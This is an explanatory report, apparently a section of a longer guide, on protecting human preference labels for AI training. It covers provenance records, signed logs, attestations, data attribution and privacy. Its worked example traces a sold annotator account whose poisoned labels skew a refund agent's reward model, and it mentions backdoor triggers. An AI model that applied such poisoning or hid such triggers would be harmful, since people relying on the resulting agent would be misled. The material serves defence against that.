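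Other methods have the same weakness. If 20% of contributors honestly disagree with the rest and the developer treats them as a 20% flip rate, the noise correction raises the majority's share to (0.8 − 0.2)/0.6, or 100%, and erases the minority view. Trim-K deletes the comparisons in which the two answers differ most, and these may include the clearest contrasts between safe and dangerous behaviour. *Users as Annotators* (2025) uses known differences in quality between models to weight each user's labels, so a user who correctly spots a stronger model's mistake could lose weight. Even the consistency filter tested by Ghafouri and colleagues changed which opinions counted, since the remaining raters were stricter about harm.

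Protecting contributors with unusual opinions can also protect an attacker. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a "welfare floor", which can guarantee that no contributor is worse off than if the model chose at random. Without one, some contributors to the chatbot data were worse off than under random choice, both with ordinary training and with random dictatorship. But if an attacker reported the exact opposite of what everyone else wants on average, the formula implies that the model could keep the guarantee only by serving the others no better on average than random choice. The paper also describes a limit on how much worse off everybody else may become when the model accommodates one person. This limit would restrain the attacker, but it would also reduce the relative weight of an honest person with unusual needs.

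The solution is to use information that isn't in the labels. On a factual question, the developer can send an unusual label to another qualified person who doesn't know the first verdict. If a second pharmacist also rejects the ibuprofen, that should count for more than any number of lay votes. Reviewing 1% of 100,000 labels this way would cost about $86,000 if each review cost as much as the first reviews in GDPval. That is expensive, but cheaper than having experts check every label, and the developer can start with subjects where a wrong answer could hurt someone.

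On questions of taste, a second opinion can't show which side is right, so developers should not delete labels for being unusual. They can limit each person's share of the labels, keep the minority's labels separate, and let users choose between preferences where the agent allows it. Some requests, such as paying refunds without checking the order, should not be open to preference. Someone has to decide which kind of question each label concerns, and that person could use this decision to silence a minority by classifying its preferences as factual errors.

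## Provenance: recording where each judgement came from

Several of these defences work only if the developer knows who made each label. If its files hold only prompts and choices, the developer can't cap one person's share of the labels about gift cards, or train a model without that person's data. Provenance is the record of who produced a piece of data, when and under what instructions, and what happened to it afterwards.

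### What to record about one label

Suppose an annotator compares the two refund trajectories and chooses A, which checks the order first. A useful record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Contributor | c-4821, a random identifier |
| Qualifications | Three years in customer service, confirmed by the supplier in January |
| Outputs shown | Trajectories A and B in full, with A on the left |
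| Instructions | Annotation guide, version 7; no rubric |
| Judgement | A is better, "because B never looked at the order" |
| Tools and time | Supplier's web page; 6 minutes on 14 April; no AI help declared |
| Review | c-0377 agreed on 16 April |
| Later edits | None |
| Training runs | Dataset release 12, reward model 7, agent 3 |

If version 7 of the guide turns out to contain a mistake, the developer can find every label made under that version. The developer can also use the order of the answers on the screen to check whether people favour the one on the left. Only the developer can complete the last row, because the supplier doesn't know which models the developer trained.

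Muthu and Shalen (2026), in *VIDS*, propose a similar record for medical images. Their sample entry gives a radiologist's identifier and credentials, the software, the date, the time spent (18 minutes) and a senior colleague's approval. It omits the instructions, which can affect a judgement as much as who makes it. Zhang and colleagues published the exact instructions for the Community Alignment dataset, which told people to follow their own opinion rather than an external rubric. A developer would therefore be wrong to treat those labels as evidence of factual accuracy.

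### How a change becomes visible

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same code, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same code. To make a digital signature, the signer signs the hash with a private key, which they keep secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce one.

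For the refund label, the process could run as follows:

1. The annotator submits the choice, and the program calculates a hash of the whole record.
2. The annotator's computer signs the hash.
3. The supplier adds the record to a log in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it.
4. At the end of each day, the supplier sends the log's latest hash to the developer.

If an intruder changes the choice from A to B, the record no longer matches its hash. The intruder can calculate a new hash without a secret key, but can't sign it as the annotator. Deleting the record breaks the link from the next entry. An insider with everyone's keys could rewrite the log from that point on, but the log's latest hash would then differ from the one the developer has kept.

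Honest corrections to the data also need a procedure. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with the FBI, the cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in three other countries, recommends that whoever revises the data sign the revision, and lists data for reinforcement learning from human feedback among the things to sign. Permanent changes should go into the database as new entries, so that the original remains. The developer should verify the database's certificate at the start of each training run and, if the check fails, abort the run and audit the data.

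These checks protect a label only after it is signed. They also depend on who holds the keys. If the supplier keeps the annotators' keys on its own servers, which is easier than asking thousands of people to keep their own, a signature shows only that someone with access to those servers recorded the label.

### From labels to models

The developer still has to connect the labels to a model. It can freeze a dataset release, hash it, and sign a statement that a particular training run took this release as input and produced these weights. Programmers already use such signed statements, called attestations, to show how software was made. SLSA is a framework for recording a program's build process and inputs. The in-toto framework records who performed each step, so that a buyer can check that the expected people carried out the expected steps in the right order. Sigstore issues signing credentials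 and keeps a public log of signatures.

Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, combine tools of this kind with hardware that isolates a training run from the company operating the computers. They tested a prototype on the fine-tuning of two language models. The tools that most teams use to log experiments are less suitable as evidence, because anyone with access can usually alter the entries without leaving a trace. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes a zero-knowledge proof, which would let a developer prove that a run used the declared data without revealing the data.

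Croissant is a machine-readable format for describing machine-learning datasets. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) sets out version 1.1, which can attach provenance to a single value. One of its examples links each image label to the annotator's identifier, gender and age. A bill of materials lists the components of a whole product. SPDX and CycloneDX, the usual formats for software bills of materials, now have fields for models and datasets.

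| Standard or tool | What it mainly describes | Can it identify who made one label? | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croissant 1.1 | Datasets and their contents | Yes, if the publisher chooses to | Common on dataset sites |
| VIDS | Annotated medical images | Yes | New, with one reference dataset |
| G7 list for AI bills of materials | Systems, models and datasets | No, only the labelling steps for a dataset | Voluntary guidance from May |
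| SPDX and CycloneDX | Components of a product | Not their usual purpose | Established for software, early for AI |
| SLSA, in-toto and Sigstore | Builds, steps and signatures | Only if each label counts as a signed step | Established for software, early for AI |

Many datasets have Croissant metadata, but the adoption figures don't show how many identify their annotators. MLCommons (2026) counted 700,000 datasets with the metadata in February, and ODI, a British institute for open data, later put the number at over 800,000 on the Hugging Face site alone. Version 1.1 was only weeks old in February, so nearly all of the 700,000 must have used earlier versions. A site can also generate the basic description automatically from an existing dataset page.

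Muthu and Shalen found that four widely used medical datasets met an average of 8% of the criteria for provenance. The criteria come from VIDS itself, so a low score was likely, but they are basic ones, such as the annotator's identity and the date. Other efforts are at an early stage. An OASIS standards committee, launched in 2025 with backing from Cisco, IBM, Intel and Microsoft, released its first draft for comment in May 2026 (OASIS, *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01*, 2026). Friedman and Leiserson (2026) report in *Driving AI Transparency* that several companies already sell AI bills of materials, but that there is no agreement on what one must contain.

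None of these sources describes what the large developers record internally about their preference data. Their records may be much better than those in public datasets.

### Tracing a sold account

Suppose the supplier discovers in June that the owner of c-4821 sold the account on 3 March. The account has submitted 1,400 labels, 900 of them since the sale, including the one in the example above. With complete records, the supplier and developer could respond in six steps.

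1. **Date the sale.** Changes in payment details, devices and working hours can narrow it down. If the sale could have happened at any time from 20 February, all labels from that date are suspect.
2. **List everything the account did.** Besides making labels, the buyer may have reviewed other people's work or written rubrics, which someone else now has to check.
3. **Follow the labels to the models.** The 900 labels went into dataset releases 12 and 13, which trained reward models 7 and 8, which trained agents 3 and 4. Any model that learned from those agents' outputs belongs on the list too.
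4. **See where the labels are concentrated.** They are 0.9% of a dataset of 100,000, which seems harmless. But 160 of them are among the 400 comparisons about refunds to gift cards, and 150 of those 160 favour paying without checking. The other 240 comparisons favour checking by 216 to 24.
5. **Have other people judge a sample again**, without seeing the first verdicts. The buyer may have been good at the job. If so, the developer could keep the labels under a corrected identity, except where it had paid for a qualification that the buyer lacks.
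6. **Remove the suspect labels and compare.** With them, the reward gap in favour of checking is ln(226/174), or 0.26. Without them, it is ln(216/24), or 2.20.

A difference that large is a good reason to retrain the agents from the last saved version that had not used the labels. If the new reward model had scored the account's own prompts almost the same as the old one, testing the agents might have been enough. Deleting the labels from the database does not change agents that have already learned from them, and further training on clean data may suppress a backdoor without removing it.

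Without contributor identifiers, the developer would have to keep or discard everything the supplier had delivered since the sale. If that was 60,000 labels, 98.5% of them would be other people's work. The developer also couldn't pick out the buyer's prompts to use as tests, so its tests might miss a trigger hidden in those prompts. If it hadn't recorded which release trained which model, it couldn't tell which agents were unaffected.

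Nobody can reliably reconstruct this information later. Muthu and Shalen converted part of a collection of lung scans to their format, but the original publishers had removed the radiologists' identities, so every annotation names the "LIDC-IDRI Radiologist Panel". The converted dataset passes all 21 of the format's automatic checks, but no one could use it to trace one radiologist's mistakes. A language model can guess at missing provenance, but *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* warns that it may invent the answer.

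### Estimating which examples caused a behaviour

Sometimes the investigation starts from the other end. An agent pays refunds to gift cards without checking, and the developer wants to know which training examples taught it to. Data attribution methods try to estimate this without retraining the model once for every example. The best-known kind, influence functions, uses the approximation

change in behaviour if example z is removed ≈ (1/N) × g(behaviour) · H⁻¹ · g(loss on z)

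N is the number of examples. Each g is a gradient, which lists how much a quantity changes when each of the model's weights changes slightly. H describes how the slope of the total loss changes as the weights change. An example scores high if removing it would shift the weights in a direction that affects the behaviour.

The approximation works best for small changes, so it can underestimate the effect of removing many similar labels. In the gift-card example, removing one label that favours paying immediately raises the gap by about 0.006, because 173 others still favour it. Adding up the estimates for all 160 labels from the sold account gives 0.82, but removing them together raises the gap by 1.94. An attacker who repeats the same lie many times therefore makes each false label look unimportant.

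Experiments show a similar pattern. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019), Koh and colleagues used simple models and found that estimates for groups of examples correlated well with the true effects but were often badly wrong in size. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), Basu, Pope and Feizi found that estimates were fairly accurate for shallow neural networks but often wrong for deeper ones. Training an agent by reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, because the labels affect the agent only through the reward model.

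Data attribution is therefore better for deciding what to investigate than whom to blame. A developer can rank the examples, add up the scores for each contributor, and then retrain a small model without the data from the most suspicious contributors. Adding up scores by contributor also requires a record of who made each label.

### What a valid signature does not prove

A valid signature shows that someone with the right key submitted the label and that nobody has altered it since. The buyer of c-4821 would have had the seller's key, so all 900 labels would pass the check. Deliberately false labels, a tired annotator's random clicks and answers pasted from a chatbot would also pass. The NSA notes that signed metadata can't by itself establish that content is true. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) also warns against treating supply-chain attestations as automatic proof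 of human authority or safety.

Alsagheer and colleagues suggest that decentralised organisations could recruit, rank and pay evaluators, with a blockchain for the audit trail and programs that automatically remove "consistently biased actors". Their small experiment tested none of this. A blockchain makes a log hard to rewrite when the parties don't trust any single keeper, but a supplier and a developer can get most of the same protection by each keeping a copy of the log's latest hash. Almost all the ERC-8004 ratings, which are also on blockchains, lack evidence that the reviewer used the agent. Automatic removal would also make it easier to exclude honest evaluators who disagree with the majority.

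A proof-of-personhood credential is one that each person can get only once and can use without giving a name. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, issues one after scanning a person's irises. If suppliers required such a credential, someone who wanted 40 accounts would need the cooperation of 40 people. That would make Sybil attacks, in which one person poses as many, more expensive, but people who already rent out their accounts could rent out their credentials as well. Repeating the scan at random moments during work would make renting harder, but would intrude considerably on workers' privacy. Even then, the credential's rightful holder could copy answers from a chatbot.

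### Traceability and contributors' privacy

Records that help to trace a bad label can also harm the person who made it if the records leak, as contractors' data reportedly did at Mercor. Employers can also misuse them. If a manager can look up who made each judgement, a contributor who keeps marking the client's preferred answers as harmful, or who reports that the target times are too short, has reason to worry.

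Pseudonyms reduce the risk because the developer sees only an identifier, such as c-4821. The supplier keeps the real name in a separate file, which can be opened only if two people agree and record the reason. The identifier should be random. If the supplier made it by hashing the contributor's email address, anyone with a list of 30,000 addresses could hash them all and find the matches almost at once. Giving each developer a different identifier for the same contributor prevents developers from combining their records, but then only the supplier can warn them all that the contributor's account has been sold.

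A pseudonym may not hide a contributor's identity. If a project has only one Hungarian-speaking cardiologist, the qualifications field would identify that person. People's judgements can also reveal who they are. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), which trains models to imitate individual annotators, cautions that repeated behaviour may reflect a person's demographic, cultural or ideological background. Public releases therefore often leave identities out, as did the dataset of painting ratings in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026). The publisher can still trace judgements to contributors if it keeps the identifiers privately.

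Selective disclosure lets people prove one fact without revealing the rest. Suppose a licensing board gives a pharmacist a digital credential containing a name, date of birth, profession and licence status. The board pairs each fact with a secret random number, hashes each pair and signs the list of hashes. The pharmacist gives the developer the signed list, the licence status and the random number paired with it. The developer hashes the status and number together and checks that the result is on the list. Without the other random numbers, the developer can't uncover the hidden facts by hashing guesses. Two developers could still recognise that they had the same list, so the board would have to issue several versions for the pharmacist to use with different clients.

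A log that nobody can change also conflicts with privacy, since European contributors may have a legal right to have their personal data deleted. The supplier can keep names and documents outside the log, where it can delete them. After a deletion, the log still shows that the same person made 1,400 labels, but not who that person was.

### Legal duties and official guidance

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on training data. Article 10 covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Providers of these systems must manage the collection, origin, annotation and labelling of their data. They must also check it for biases and make sure it is representative enough for its purpose and as free of errors as possible. Under Annex IV, their technical documentation must cover the data's provenance and the labelling procedures. An agent that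 only answers a shop's customers would normally fall outside these rules.

No provider has to comply with Article 10 yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, published on 24 July 2026, postponed them. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products, and explains that companies were still waiting for the technical standards they would need. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment also widens the legal basis for using personal data to detect certain biases. That could make it easier to check whether a panel of annotators is skewed.

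Under a separate duty, anyone who has put a new general-purpose model on the EU market since 2 August 2025 must publish a summary of its training content. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027. The summary describes broad categories of sources but does not have to identify contributors or list individual judgements, so it would not help trace a sold account.

The American guidance is more specific about signatures but is not binding. The NSA's recommendations are best practices, and CISA's list of minimum elements for software bills of materials, updated in July 2026, covers all software. The Australian agency that co-published the list, ASD's ACSC (2026), says AI systems may need additional elements. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) suggests some, including a hash for each dataset and a description of how people labelled it, but says its elements "are not mandatory".

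None of these rules or guidelines requires a record for every label, so for now a developer that wants one has to require it in the contract. The NSA advises buyers to consider demanding a formal certification that a dataset contains no known compromised data. A supplier can honestly sign that without checking the data carefully. A developer would learn more by picking 50 labels at random and asking the supplier to produce the full record for each within a day.
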